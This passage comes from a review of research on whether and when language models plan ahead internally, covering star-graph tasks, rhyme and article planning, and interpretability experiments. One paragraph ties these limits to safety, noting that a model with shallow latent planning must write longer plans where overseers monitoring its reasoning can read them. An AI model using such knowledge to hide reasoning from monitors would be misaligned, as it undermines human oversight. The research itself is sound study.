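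Such a model has found the right branch, but its accuracy can be lower than guessing would give, because 9 is never a possible first step.

In the trained models, discovering a strategy is close to all-or-nothing, while the ability to execute it weakens gradually. Accuracy would rise suddenly during training at five steps, then fall gradually as the finished model was tested on deeper graphs.

### Models that have not trained on the task

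Xu and colleagues also tested language models without fine-tuning them on star graphs. They instructed the models to give only the answer and turned off GPT-5.4's written reasoning. In some tests, the prompt included three solved examples of the same size. The table gives average skill across the five branch counts.

| | 3 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.78 | −0.01 |
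| GPT-4o, three examples in the prompt | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.07 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4, no examples | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| GPT-5.4, three examples in the prompt | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.63 |

With examples in the prompt, GPT-5.4 performed above chance at seven steps and failed at eight. Without examples, Xu and colleagues put its limit at five steps, but that figure depends on a strict threshold and only 100 test graphs per setting. One more correct answer on the six-step graphs with ten branches would have raised the limit to six.

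At five steps, fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 with examples had similar average scores but different patterns across settings. GPT-4o averaged 0.78 because it was almost perfect in four settings and at chance in the fifth, while GPT-5.4 averaged 0.82 and scored between 0.70 and 0.92 in every setting. Depending on the setting, fine-tuning either taught GPT-4o the strategy or failed to, whereas GPT-5.4 already had a partly reliable strategy from its general training.

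General training presumably includes problems of many depths, so it resembles Saparov and colleagues' mixture more than training on a single depth. That could explain why the prompted models weaken gradually. It also means that GPT-5.4's seven steps don't measure the same thing as the small transformer's three. Xu and colleagues treat the seven steps as a lower bound on what GPT-5.4 could discover with fine-tuning, because fine-tuning did at least as well as prompting in every other model they tested. But nobody knows what GPT-5.4's original training included, and the model may have learned to follow chains of links from easier cases.

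Xu and colleagues are interested in these limits because of safety research. If a model can plan only a few steps internally, it has to write out longer plans, which people monitoring its written reasoning can then read. They take the small gain from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4 as a sign that the limit is unlikely to disappear suddenly in stronger models.

Other models were tested on different tasks, so their results can't be added directly to the table. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* tested Claude Opus 4.5 on chains of table look-ups, where each answer is the entry to find in the next table. With the problem repeated in the prompt, the model had perfect accuracy at two and three look-ups and above 75% at four. The task is similar to tracing a branch, since each step only requires finding a matching label, and performance again weakened before it failed.

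A more recent LessWrong post, *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, found GPT-6 Astra much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at questions that chain several facts together, again without written reasoning. Astra was good at some of the questions Sol failed, mediocre at others and bad at the rest. These questions require recalling facts as well as combining them, so better recall could explain some of the improvement.

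Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measured how long a task, in human working time, models can complete with 50% success without written reasoning. This length was about three minutes for GPT-5.5, and across models it doubled roughly every 373 days (95% confidence interval 167 to 691). The trend is smooth, but it combines many kinds of question, and a three-minute task can involve many shallow steps or a few deep ones. The trend could therefore rise steadily even if the longest chain of dependent steps each model can complete rarely changed.

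## Planning for upcoming words in language models of different sizes

The graph tests in the last section mostly recorded a model's answers, so they could not show what the model had represented while producing them. In ordinary text, researchers can look for a representation of a word that the model has not yet written, then change that representation and see how the sentence changes. The results so far suggest that this kind of planning becomes more reliable as models grow, but the size at which this happens differs between kinds of sentence.

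### A rhyme chosen before the line

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model Anthropic released in October 2024, completed a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with the line "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) investigated when the model chose the last word. They expected it to improvise, waiting until the end of the line to look for a word that rhymed and made sense.

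Individual neurons in a language model are hard to interpret because most take part in many unrelated computations. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a substitute for the model's feed-forward layers, called a cross-layer transcoder. It roughly reproduces the layers' outputs using 30 million features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many of the features correspond to something recognisable, such as a word or a sound. They then traced which features had contributed to a given output word, directly or through other features. The substitute is imperfect and the method takes the attention patterns as given, so the result is only a hypothesis about the original model. The researchers tested it by suppressing or injecting features in that model.

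The researchers traced "rabbit" back to the line break after "grab it". There, before the model had written any of the second line, features for the rhyming sound activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model ended the line with "habit" instead. The planned word also influenced the words before it. The "rabbit" features helped produce the word "like" by activating features for comparisons, and the comparison disappeared when the ending changed.

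Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined, possibly because the model does not always plan or because the transcoder lacks features for some words. In a separate test of how often a plan determines a line's ending, they injected "rabbit" or "green" as the planned word in a random sample of 25 poems. The model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. An injected plan could override the rhyme, as when the model followed a first line ending in "Claude" with a second line ending in "green".

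This is strong evidence that one model sometimes plans a line around its last word. It reveals little about how common such planning is, because the method gave satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and they chose to present successful cases. It also can't show how the ability arises, which requires comparing models or checkpoints.

### Why decoding a future word is not enough

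Before this, most research had looked for information about later text without testing whether the model used it. In 2023, Pal and colleagues recovered several upcoming tokens from the activations at a single position, though they did not call this planning. Later studies decoded the topic of the next paragraph, the length of a coming answer and the character that a story was about to introduce. In 2024, Wu and colleagues asked whether such information is there for later use or only because it helps with the current prediction.

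How far ahead researchers can decode a model's upcoming words depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measured how much information a model's activations before its answer share with those later in the answer. The shared information fell quickly with distance on text generated from a formal grammar, but on path-finding problems it stayed high and sometimes peaked at a later step.

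Probes can also decode events far ahead because the text is predictable. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, had four open models of 24 to 32 billion parameters write 2,000 stories. They trained probes to predict whether coming events would change a character's mind, a relationship or the outside world. In every model, the probes beat the base rates at least four events ahead. But they clearly beat predictors based only on the text so far at just one event ahead, so an attentive reader may be able to guess much of what the probes predicted beyond that.

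In the same stories, accurate decoding did not guarantee control. Gemma-4-31B had the most accurate probes, but in a pilot test, steering along a probe's direction did not control its stories as intended. Steering did work in OLMo-3.1-32B at high strengths, but Jung and colleagues applied it at every token of the story, so the result doesn't show that an early representation determined later events.

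Hanna and Ameisen argue that only causal evidence can establish planning. They therefore require both forward planning, in which an early representation causes a specific later word, and backward planning, in which that representation also shapes the words in between. For example, a model that completes "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin" may already represent Austin when it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. This would be forward planning but probably not backward planning, because the model would write "is" whatever the capital was.

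Hanna and Ameisen repeated one of the earlier decoding experiments to show the difference. They gave models the first sentence of a story and asked for a second sentence introducing a new animal. In some models, a probe on the prompt's last token predicted the animal fairly well, with F1 scores of 0.6 to 0.7 in Llama-3-8B. They then replaced all the activations at that token with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The model switched to that animal in fewer than 10% of cases and usually kept the original one.

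The plan could have spanned several tokens, in which case replacing one would not be enough. But the sentences gave little sign of preparation. A typical one introduced "a small, curious fox", and those adjectives fit many other animals.

### Choosing "an" because of "accountant"

A model completing "Someone who handles financial records is" has to choose an article before it writes the noun. The probability of "an" should therefore equal the combined probability of all the continuations in which the next word begins with a vowel sound:

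P(an) = Σ P(an, w)

Suppose the next noun should be "accountant" 70% of the time, "bookkeeper" 20% and "treasurer" 10%. A model that predicts these nouns before the article can give "an" the correct probability of 70%. Without that prediction, it can only use how common each article is, and "a" is much more common. So although training rewards only accurate prediction of the next token, in this case it also encourages the model to predict the word after it.

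Hanna and Ameisen tested this on 458 descriptions of professions and objects, of which 353 called for "a" and 105 for "an". A model that always answered "a" would be right 77% of the time, so they scored the two articles separately. A second task used arithmetic problems such as "At first there were 2 cats. Then, 1 went away. Now, there", where the model must choose between "is" and "are" before it gives the number. The table shows how the Qwen-3 models did on the rarer answer in each task.

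| Parameters | Chooses "an" when correct | Chooses "is" when correct | Planning features active when the answer is "an" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 1.7 billion | Never; always "a" | Fails | Very few |
| 4 billion | Sometimes | Just below chance | Many when it is right, far fewer when it is wrong |
| 8 billion | More often | Always | Many when it is right, far fewer when it is wrong |
| 14 billion | Over 80% of the time | Always | Many in both cases |

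Missing knowledge does not fully explain the failures. When Hanna and Ameisen supplied the correct article, models of all sizes could often name the intended noun. In the arithmetic problems, even the smallest models always gave the right number after the right verb, but they also gave it after the wrong one, producing phrases like "there are 1 dog". They could do the subtraction but did not use the result in time to choose the verb.

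The article test probably understates planning somewhat. "A bookkeeper" is a good answer to the example, but a model that planned it would fail the test because it didn't choose "an". Hanna and Ameisen acknowledge that models don't always plan the intended word.

### Removing and strengthening the plan

Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders to look for planning features in each Qwen model from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They defined planning features as those active at the last word of the prompt and associated with the intended noun. They found such features for words like "accountant". These features activated others that made the model more likely to output "an".

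To test this account, they set the planning features to zero in examples that a model got right, and the probability of "an" fell. In examples that it got wrong, they multiplied the features by five, and the probability of "an" rose sharply. Neither change had much effect when the answer was "a", presumably because a model needs no plan to choose the default. Amplifying random features did not improve performance.

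One objection is that this may not involve working back from the noun. "Accountant" and "an" often occur together, so a feature for the noun might raise the probability of "an" directly, as a side effect. To isolate this direct effect, Hanna and Ameisen changed the planning features while holding all other features fixed. Removing the planning features then did much less harm, and amplifying them hurt as often as it helped, so most of their influence must pass through intermediate features.

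A model might also treat "an accountant" as a single long word, and starting that word would require no planning. This is much less plausible for "is 1 dog left", where the verb depends on the result of a sum. Planning features also influenced the choice of verb, mainly when the answer was "is".

### Mechanisms that work only some of the time

The mid-sized models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, planned unreliably. Such planning can fail in at least two ways: the model may not activate the planned word early enough, or the planned word may not influence the article. Far fewer planning features were active in examples these models got wrong than in those they got right. Amplifying the active features often corrected the article, which suggests that the planned word could already influence it but was activated too weakly.

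Whether a model plans therefore varies from sentence to sentence. The 8-billion-parameter model plans "accountant" strongly enough in only some sentences, and its score depends on how many. The 14-billion-parameter model activates planning features more consistently, so planning becomes more reliable after the mechanism first appears. Testing only whether a model has planning features would miss most of this improvement.

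A model can have the planning mechanism and still fail to choose "an", because a planning feature can raise the probability of "an" from 5% to 40% without changing the output. In the two smallest models, however, Hanna and Ameisen seldom found any active planning features, so weak planning alone does not explain why those models fail.

The published results don't show whether planning is graded within a single sentence. The feature counts are averages, which could come from a mechanism that switches fully on in some sentences and stays off in others, or from one that varies continuously in strength. Plotting the strength of the planning features for each sentence would help distinguish the two.

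Scores on the two tasks also rise differently with size in the same models. The score for "an" rises smoothly from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, while the score for "is" goes from just below chance at 4 billion to perfect at 8 billion. With no model in between, we can't tell how steep that second rise is. Size alone doesn't explain it. Hanna and Ameisen also tested the base versions of these models, which had not been trained to follow instructions, and none of them scored high on "is", although they could do the sums. On "an", the base versions did slightly better than the instruction-trained versions.

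### The same models in Spanish and Chinese

The mechanism does not carry over to every task of the same form. In Spanish, a model has to choose "el" or "la" to match the gender of the noun that follows. Hanna and Ameisen tested this with 411 descriptions, such as one of a sea animal with eight tentacles ("el pulpo", the octopus). Scores on "la" improved with model size but never exceeded 60%. The models had few planning features in these examples, and changing those features had little effect. Some of these features represented the English word, which has no gender.

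Results were better in Chinese, which Qwen models handle well. Chinese puts a measure word between a number and a noun, like "loaves" in "two loaves of bread", and the right measure word depends on the noun. Hanna and Ameisen replaced the planning features for one noun, such as "painting", with those for another, such as "bird". The measure word changed as predicted in 20% of cases in the smallest model, and this rose to 52% with scale. They used pairs drawn from only ten sentences, so the trend is more informative than the exact figures.

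### Rhymes without preparation

Choosing an article or a verb requires planning one or two words ahead. To look for longer plans, Hanna and Ameisen gave the Qwen models the first lines of 985 couplets. The 14-billion-parameter model found a proper rhyme about 60% of the time, but mostly without planning the line the way Claude 3.5 Haiku had.

The larger models usually show little sign of planning at the start of the second line. Near the end of that line, features that signal an approaching line ending become active. They direct attention back to the end of the first line. Features for the sound of that ending then become active in the second line and lead the model to produce a rhyming word. When Hanna and Ameisen strengthened the line-ending features near the start of the second line, most models rhymed more than two tokens early.

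They then tested for both kinds of planning by suppressing the sound features at the end of the first line and adding those from a couplet with a different rhyme. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. Smaller models switched less often, so forward planning increased with model size.

Passing the test for forward planning doesn't show that a model had chosen a rhyme before it began the line, so backward planning matters more here. A model that improvises also has to look up the sound of the first line at some point, and it will find the wrong one if researchers have changed the stored sound.

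To test this, Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from the lines that the models had written with the new rhyme injected. With the injection still in place, a model was about equally likely to produce the new rhyme after these lines as after the original ones, although the new lines should have made it more likely if the model had prepared for that rhyme. Without the injection, the models went back to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time, even after the new lines.

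The injection changed the earlier words, and in the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models it changed them more than random sampling variation did. But these changes didn't make the new rhyme fit better, so a different line alone is not evidence of backward planning. Researchers also disagree about where in the text models store rhyme plans. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, found no rhyme plans at the line break in models of up to 2.6 billion parameters.

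Some results hinted at an ability between the two extremes, which looks like planning for short phrases at most. In a few couplets, the 14-billion-parameter model had a feature for a specific rhyming word, such as "night", a few tokens before it wrote that word. Hanna and Ameisen took such features from each model's couplets and strengthened them in the middle of simple children's stories. Sometimes the model built a phrase around the word, such as "in the night" or "had a recurring dream". Larger models did this more often, but even at 14 billion parameters only about 10% of outputs contained the word, stayed coherent and adapted the words before it.

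### Piecemeal planning

Hanna and Ameisen conclude that the models learn to plan for one kind of task at a time, rather than acquiring planning as a general ability. Which tasks a model learns to plan for depends on its capacity, the difficulty of the task, and how far planning reduces the training loss. The choice between "a" and "an" comes up constantly in English text, whereas couplets are rare. A small model may not have the capacity to learn to plan for either, a larger one may learn to plan for "a" and "an", and a still larger one may learn both.

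Hanna and Ameisen suspect that backward planning develops slowly because it needs a separate solution for each task. A plan for "accountant" has to affect the preceding article, while a plan for "rabbit" has to affect the structure of a whole line. Ordinary training also barely penalizes a missing plan. If the model wrongly predicts "a", the training text still supplies "an", and the model can then predict "accountant". The star-graph networks had a similar problem because their input always contained the correct earlier steps. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning on a model's own text may create more pressure to plan, since the model then has to continue from its own mistakes.

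A different model family shows the same unevenness within a single task. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) tested Gemma-2-2B on the carrot couplet, which the model completed with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". They looked for features that encoded a future word. Suppressing such a feature also had to remove that word from the output and change the next word and some of the words in between. No feature met these requirements, and features for "habit" affected the output only just before the model wrote that word.

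On short programming problems, the same model sometimes planned. In one problem, it had to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which has index 1 in Python. After naming the list, the model wrote a comma to introduce a sorting rule that would contain the "1". When Nainani and colleagues suppressed an early feature for "1", the model closed the bracket instead, and the program failed its test. In other cases, the model switched between planning and improvising on similar problems, and even from one token to the next.

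They also compared the model before and after instruction training. On problems that the instruction-trained version could solve, the earlier version consistently handled the cases that needed no planning but did worse on the cases that needed it. Because the earlier version already showed some planning, they conclude that instruction training refined the ability instead of creating it. However, the cases that needed planning may simply have been harder, which would also explain part of the difference.

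Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, report that planning starts in much smaller models than Hanna and Ameisen found. They steered 23 models at a single token, at the end of a question or of a couplet's first line. In models as small as 1 billion parameters, the steering changed both the eventual answer or rhyme and the words leading up to it. The two results are compatible if small models can follow a strong plan supplied by researchers but seldom form their own. Hanna and Ameisen's amplification test also suggests this, because with amplification the mid-sized models succeeded on sentences where they had failed unaided.

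The size at which planning emerges therefore depends on the task, on whether researchers supply the plan, and on how often the model has to succeed.

### Larger and newer models

Qwen-3-14B is far weaker than the strongest models of late 2026. Hanna and Ameisen chose simple tasks partly because it does poorly on more complex planning. GPT-5.4 reached a greater depth than Qwen 3-8B on the star graphs, and developers have released stronger models since. Anthropic has not published the size of Claude 3.5 Haiku, but Jacopin estimates that it is two to three orders of magnitude larger than models of 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. If that is right, even the lightweight model in which Lindsey and colleagues found planning was well over ten times the size of Qwen-3-14B.

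*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative causal test on a much stronger model, returning to the carrot couplet with Claude Opus 4.6. The method trains one copy of the model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from that description. The description of the activation at the line break mentioned "rabbit" as the likely ending.

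Such descriptions can be wrong and sometimes include details that were never in the text, according to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). To test this one, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's activity at the line break. When they added it strongly enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit". "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, and one new line compared the hunger to that of "a ferocious mouse".

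The intervention worked only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd. Replacing the activation outright worked consistently on Claude 3.5 Haiku but had no effect on Opus 4.6. The researchers suggest that Opus 4.6's plan may be spread over several tokens or matter most at a different layer from the one they changed, so the lack of effect doesn't show that the newer model plans less.

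The test also covers only one couplet, which Lindsey and colleagues published in March 2025. Opus 4.6 may have seen the "rabbit" line in training and recalled it instead of planning a new one. Because the two Claude models differ in much more than size, comparing them can't extend the Qwen curve. Extending it would require running the same tests on a series of larger models, with enough new couplets to measure how often each one plans.

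## Where rhyme plans are stored, and why tests disagree

Three 2026 studies of rhyming couplets reached conclusions that look incompatible, but most of their measurements agree. The studies used different criteria for a plan. Maar and colleagues found planning in models from 1 billion parameters upwards. Ma and Rui found a rhyme plan at the line break in only one of 14 models, and Jacopin found none there in four models of up to 2.6 billion parameters.

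Two positions matter in a couplet whose first line ends "a sudden sense of fright": the word "fright", which sets the rhyme (the cue word), and the line break after it. Any model that rhymes has to use the cue word at some point, even if it improvises and looks back only when the second line is nearly finished. The line break has no sound of its own, so if activity there determines the rhyme, the model must have copied information about the sound to it before writing the second line. Lindsey and colleagues found the plan in Claude 3.5 Haiku at the line break.

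### Steering at the cue word

Maar and colleagues used ten rhyme families, such as words that rhyme with "king". For each family, they averaged a model's activations over 85 first lines. To switch a couplet from one family to another, they added this vector at a single token:

v = 1.5 × (average for the new family − average for the old family)

The researchers steered 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using the layer and position that worked best in each. Steering at the cue word worked in every model. Most models then produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally produced the correct one, and only the models worst at rhyming did so much less often.

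This result alone doesn't show planning, because steering at the cue word would also change the rhyme of a model that improvises. Evidence for planning therefore has to come from the words before the rhyme.

Maar and colleagues tested those words by regeneration. The first line of one couplet describes a house built of "reddish brick", and Gemma-2-9B continued "And stood for years, enduring every trick". The researchers removed the first line and the word "trick", then had the model complete "And stood for years, enduring every". If the model had prepared for the rhyme, these remaining words should make an "-ick" word more likely, even though the prompt no longer contains a line to rhyme with.

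Some lines will end in an "-ick" word by chance, so the researchers used the average frequency of the other rhyme families among the regenerated words as a baseline. In a made-up example, a model regenerates an "-ick" word for 20% of its "-ick" lines, and a word from each of the other families for 2% on average. The 18 points above the 2% baseline are the evidence of preparation. All 23 models scored above their baselines. For lines written under steering, the models also regenerated the new rhyme nearly as often as they regenerated the intended rhyme for ordinary lines.

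A model can pass this test without planning the whole line. When the researchers steered the brick couplet towards "-ain", the favoured ending changed from "every trick" to "sun and rain". Both versions match up to "enduring", so preparing only the last two or three words would be enough. Subject matter could also help a model pass. First lines that end in "night" or "light" are often about darkness, and a second line on the same subject may make "night" likely even if the model didn't prepare for it. The chance baseline doesn't remove this effect, and a steering vector averaged over such lines might also carry some of the subject matter.

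Hanna and Ameisen found little backward planning in Qwen-3's couplets, using a stricter test than regeneration. They compared lines written for an injected rhyme with the model's original lines, to control for how easily the model reaches that rhyme anyway. But their test could miss weak preparation, because the injection was still pushing the model towards the new rhyme after both sets of lines.

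Larger models generally scored higher on regeneration, and steering generally changed their second lines more. Large and small models differed much less in how early in the line the first change appeared. Size therefore seems to affect the strength of the preparation more than its timing.

Comparisons between model families are less reliable. In a partial replication on three of the 23 models, Jacopin found that the steering vectors' lengths ranged from 4 in Llama-3.2-1B to 116 in Gemma-2-2B, so multiplying them all by 1.5 produces interventions of very different sizes. Steering lowered Llama-3.2-3B's rhyme rate from 60% to 30% but raised Gemma-2-2B's by 20 percentage points. Vector length is an imperfect measure of how much steering disturbs a model, since ordinary activations also differ in size between models.

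### Reading the line break and replacing it

Ma and Rui first had models complete 1,200 couplets and trained probes to predict the rhyming word from the activations at a single position. They measured how much better the probes did at the line break than at the first word of the second line, using the layer where this gap was largest. A model that merely carried the rhyme forward from word to word should show little difference between the two positions.

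In Gemma-3, the gap grew from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. In Qwen-3 and Llama-3 models of up to 8 billion parameters, it was indistinguishable from zero, but it was clearly positive in the largest model of each family. The rhyming word came about eight tokens after the line break. On ordinary text, probes predicting the token eight positions ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies, so the signal is specific to rhyming.

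Then they took five pairs of prompts that differed only in the cue word, such as "fright" and "fear", and replaced one prompt's activations with the other's at one position in every layer. They generated 20 completions for each pair. The table shows how often the new line took the other prompt's rhyme.

| Model | Cue word replaced | Line break replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15% | 2% |
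| Qwen3-4B | 42% | 7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 53% | 2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 63% | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 78% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3 1B | 59% | 2% |
| Llama-3 3B | 87% | 0% |
| Llama-3 8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

In Qwen-3, the effect of the cue word rises steadily with model size, probably in part because larger models rhyme better. The effect of the line break stays low in every model except Gemma-3-27B. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B have readable information about the rhyme at the line break, but they still take the rhyme from the cue word.

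Replacing one layer at a time shows where the effect in Gemma-3-27B moves from the cue word to the line break. In the early layers, only the cue word has an effect. Its effect drops sharply around layer 30 of 62, while the line break's effect rises to a peak of 63% at layer 33. Ma and Rui call this a handoff. When they repeated the experiment with steering vectors, the line break's effect reached 85% to 95% in Gemma-3-27B, but the other two large models still showed almost none.

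Attention heads copy information from the cue word to the line break. Ma and Rui ranked heads by how strongly they attend from the line break to the cue word, then replaced the outputs of the top few. Replacing up to three had almost no effect, but replacing five changed the rhyme in 46% of completions. When they changed only the information that the five heads took from the cue word, the rhyme changed in 57% of completions. Replacing everything at the line break in the best layer changed it in 63%, so the five heads accounted for about 90% of that effect. Replacing randomly chosen heads or the feed-forward steps had no effect.

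Gemma-3-27B uses a second copy of the rhyme, held at the line break, but can do without it. When Maar and colleagues stopped later words from attending to the line break, the model still rhymed and planned well. It also did well when they blocked attention to only the cue word, but not when they blocked both. Its regeneration scores were highest when both were available.

### Small models and the line break

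Jacopin looked for the Haiku result in Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-1B and two small Qwen-3 models. These models rhyme reliably only when the prompt contains several lines of verse, so Jacopin tested them on four-line poems.

In one experiment, Jacopin injected features for a new rhyming word, strongly but briefly, at the last line break and had the models write the fourth line. In one set of tests on Gemma-2-2B, the injected word, "around", became the first word of 703 out of 720 lines, but the rhyme at the end of the line stayed the same.

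Among lines that didn't contain the injected word, "around", the number ending in the new rhyme fell from 17 to zero. The total rose from 21 to 38, but it is misleading because many of those lines contained "around" twice or ended with it.

Injecting features can fail because the researcher chose the wrong ones, so Jacopin also used activation patching, which doesn't require choosing features. The prompts in each pair were identical except for the last word of the third line. Jacopin replaced all activations at the line break, in every layer, with those from the other prompt. The rhyme switched in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without patching, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experiment could have detected an effect as small as a switch in about 1.4% of lines.

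The line break did contain information about the cue word, since its activations differed between the two prompts. With patching, the model also began its new line with the other prompt's cue word in 33 cases, compared with 4 without patching. So the information influenced the next word but not the rhyme.

This patching result covers only Gemma-2-2B. Llama-3.2-1B rhymed in at most 8% of lines on the prompts that the test required, too few to detect a change. Even Gemma-2-2B produced the expected rhyme in only 28% of unpatched lines. Jacopin reports the Haiku result as "not recovered" in these models, not as refuted, and considers three explanations:

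- The models are too small, and planning at the line break appears somewhere between 2.6 billion parameters and the size of Haiku.
- The models do plan there, but in a form that the transcoder features can't reveal. The patching result counts against this in Gemma-2-2B, because patching doesn't depend on those features.
- The models improvise. Jacopin considers this the simplest account, but notes that it is an inference from finding nothing.

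The experiments also don't rule out a plan stored at the cue word, because Jacopin intervened at the line break.

### Three meanings of having a plan

The results fit together once we separate the criteria.

| Criterion | Models that meet it |
|---|---|
| A probe reads the rhyme better at the line break than at the next word | All four Gemma-3 models, and the largest Qwen-3 and Llama-3 models |
| Steering at the cue word changes the rhyme | All 23 models that Maar and colleagues tested |
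| The second line alone makes its rhyme likelier than chance | The same 23 models |
| Changing the line break changes the rhyme | Gemma-3-27B clearly, and Gemma-2-9B in steering tests |

Even 1-billion-parameter models have a plan by the second and third criteria, but a 70-billion-parameter model has none by the fourth. Jacopin's negative result concerns the fourth criterion and is consistent with Maar and colleagues, who also found that steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B.

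None of these criteria is a complete test of planning. Causal storage at the line break is the best evidence of an early plan, because it shows that the model stored the information before starting the second line and later used it. But a model could store the rhyme early and use it only at the last word, which would be forward planning without backward planning. Ma and Rui counted only final rhymes, so their experiment can't rule this out.

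A model could also plan well without storing anything at the line break. If every word of the second line can attend to the cue word, the model can prepare for the rhyme from the start of that line. Llama-3.1-70B might do this, and a test at the line break would miss it. The fourth criterion is therefore mainly about how information travels through the network.

Finding where a model stores a rhyme doesn't establish when the model uses it. In Gemma-2-9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that carry the rhyme from the cue word and the line break to the words of the second line. In four couplets, giving these heads the activity they had under steering reproduced 59% to 93% of the steering's effect on the next word. The rhyme is available before the second line begins, and the heads attend to both positions throughout that line, but they usually influence the next word only near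 the end.

Tests also give different results because they count different things as a plan. Nainani and colleagues counted a feature as planning only if it pointed to a specific future word, and they found no planning in Gemma-2-2B's version of the carrot couplet. They did find features for sounds, such as a final "t", but their definition excludes these. The vectors that Maar and colleagues used represent whole families of rhymes, so a model can pass their test by planning a sound without planning a specific word.

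Plans for particular words seem to be weaker in these models. When Maar and colleagues tried to steer towards "night" or "light" in a couplet where both would rhyme, the word's probability changed by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma-2-9B and 50 in Gemma-3-27B. They suggest that planning for specific words may emerge with size. The test is weak evidence of a trend because it used one couplet and vectors based on a handful of others. Such a trend would help explain why Lindsey and colleagues found word-level plans in the much larger Haiku.

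### Whether Gemma-3-27B shows a jump

Replacing the line break changed none of Gemma-3-12B's 100 completions but 67 of Gemma-3-27B's. Random variation between completions can't explain a difference that large. Ma and Rui describe storage of the rhyme plan at the line break as an emergent phenomenon tied to a particular size and architecture.

The evidence for a jump is weaker than it looks from the two numbers. The larger model is more than twice the size of the smaller one, and there is no Gemma-3 model in between, so a model of intermediate size might have an intermediate success rate. Each size is also represented by a single training run. The 63% average for Gemma-3-27B comes from only five pairs of prompts, whose success rates in the best layer ranged from 40% to 90%, giving a 95% interval of 48% to 78%. Testing more prompts would narrow that interval, but it wouldn't show how a 20-billion-parameter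 model would perform.

Other families don't show a threshold at the same size. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B are larger than Gemma-3-27B but show almost no effect at the line break. Gemma-2-9B is smaller than Gemma-3-12B but shows an effect there when steered. Something about the architecture or training of these two Gemma models must matter, but nobody has identified what. Instruction training alone doesn't explain the effect, since Maar and colleagues found it in both the base and the instruction-trained versions.

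The scoring could also make a gradual change look abrupt, because the line can end in only one rhyme. When researchers replace the line break but not the cue word, the model receives conflicting information about the rhyme from the two positions. Suppose that it takes a share w of its information from the line break and the rest from the cue word, and that the rhyme at the line break wins with probability

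1 / (1 + e^(−10(2w − 1)))

| Share taken from the line break (w) | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines that take the new rhyme | 0.2% | 2% | 12% | 50% | 88% |

The formula is invented, but any competition between two sources of information can produce this pattern. A smaller model that took 20% or 30% of its information from the line break would appear not to use it at all. The attention-head experiment hints at such competition, since replacing three heads had almost no effect and replacing five changed nearly half of the rhymes. Measuring the log odds between the two rhymes would show a gradual shift, because in this example they rise by the same amount at every step.

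Even a real jump would not mean that planning appeared suddenly in Gemma-3. The 12-billion-parameter model already relied on the cue word, and probes detected the rhyme signal at the line break in models as small as 1 billion parameters. At 27 billion, the model also began to use the rhyme information at the line break. This change may improve planning, since both Gemma models that use the line break this way score well on the planning measures, but Maar and colleagues leave open whether it causes the high scores.

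None of the three studies followed a model through training. Ma and Rui's patching method needs only 100 completions per setting and no additional training, so researchers could repeat it at many checkpoints of the same model. They would first have to find a model that has published checkpoints and stores its rhymes at the line break.

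## Whether the shape of emergence says anything about kinds

The shape of a learning curve, whether a jump or a smooth rise, is weak evidence of whether planners and non-planners differ in kind or only in degree. A kind requires several properties that occur together for a common reason, and a learning curve usually tracks only one property.

### What a natural kind could be

On the strictest account, every natural kind has an essence, which is a property or set of properties that all its members have and nothing else has. The chemical elements are the standard example. An atom is gold if and only if its nucleus has 79 protons. Some philosophers add that there can be no smooth transition between two kinds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) illustrates this with chlorine and argon, whose nuclei have 17 and 18 protons. No atom lies between them, because a nucleus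 can't have 17.5 protons. If there were intermediate cases, people would have to decide where to draw the line, and the division would no longer be a natural one.

If that requirement holds, a smooth series of networks from non-planners to planners would show that planners are not a kind.

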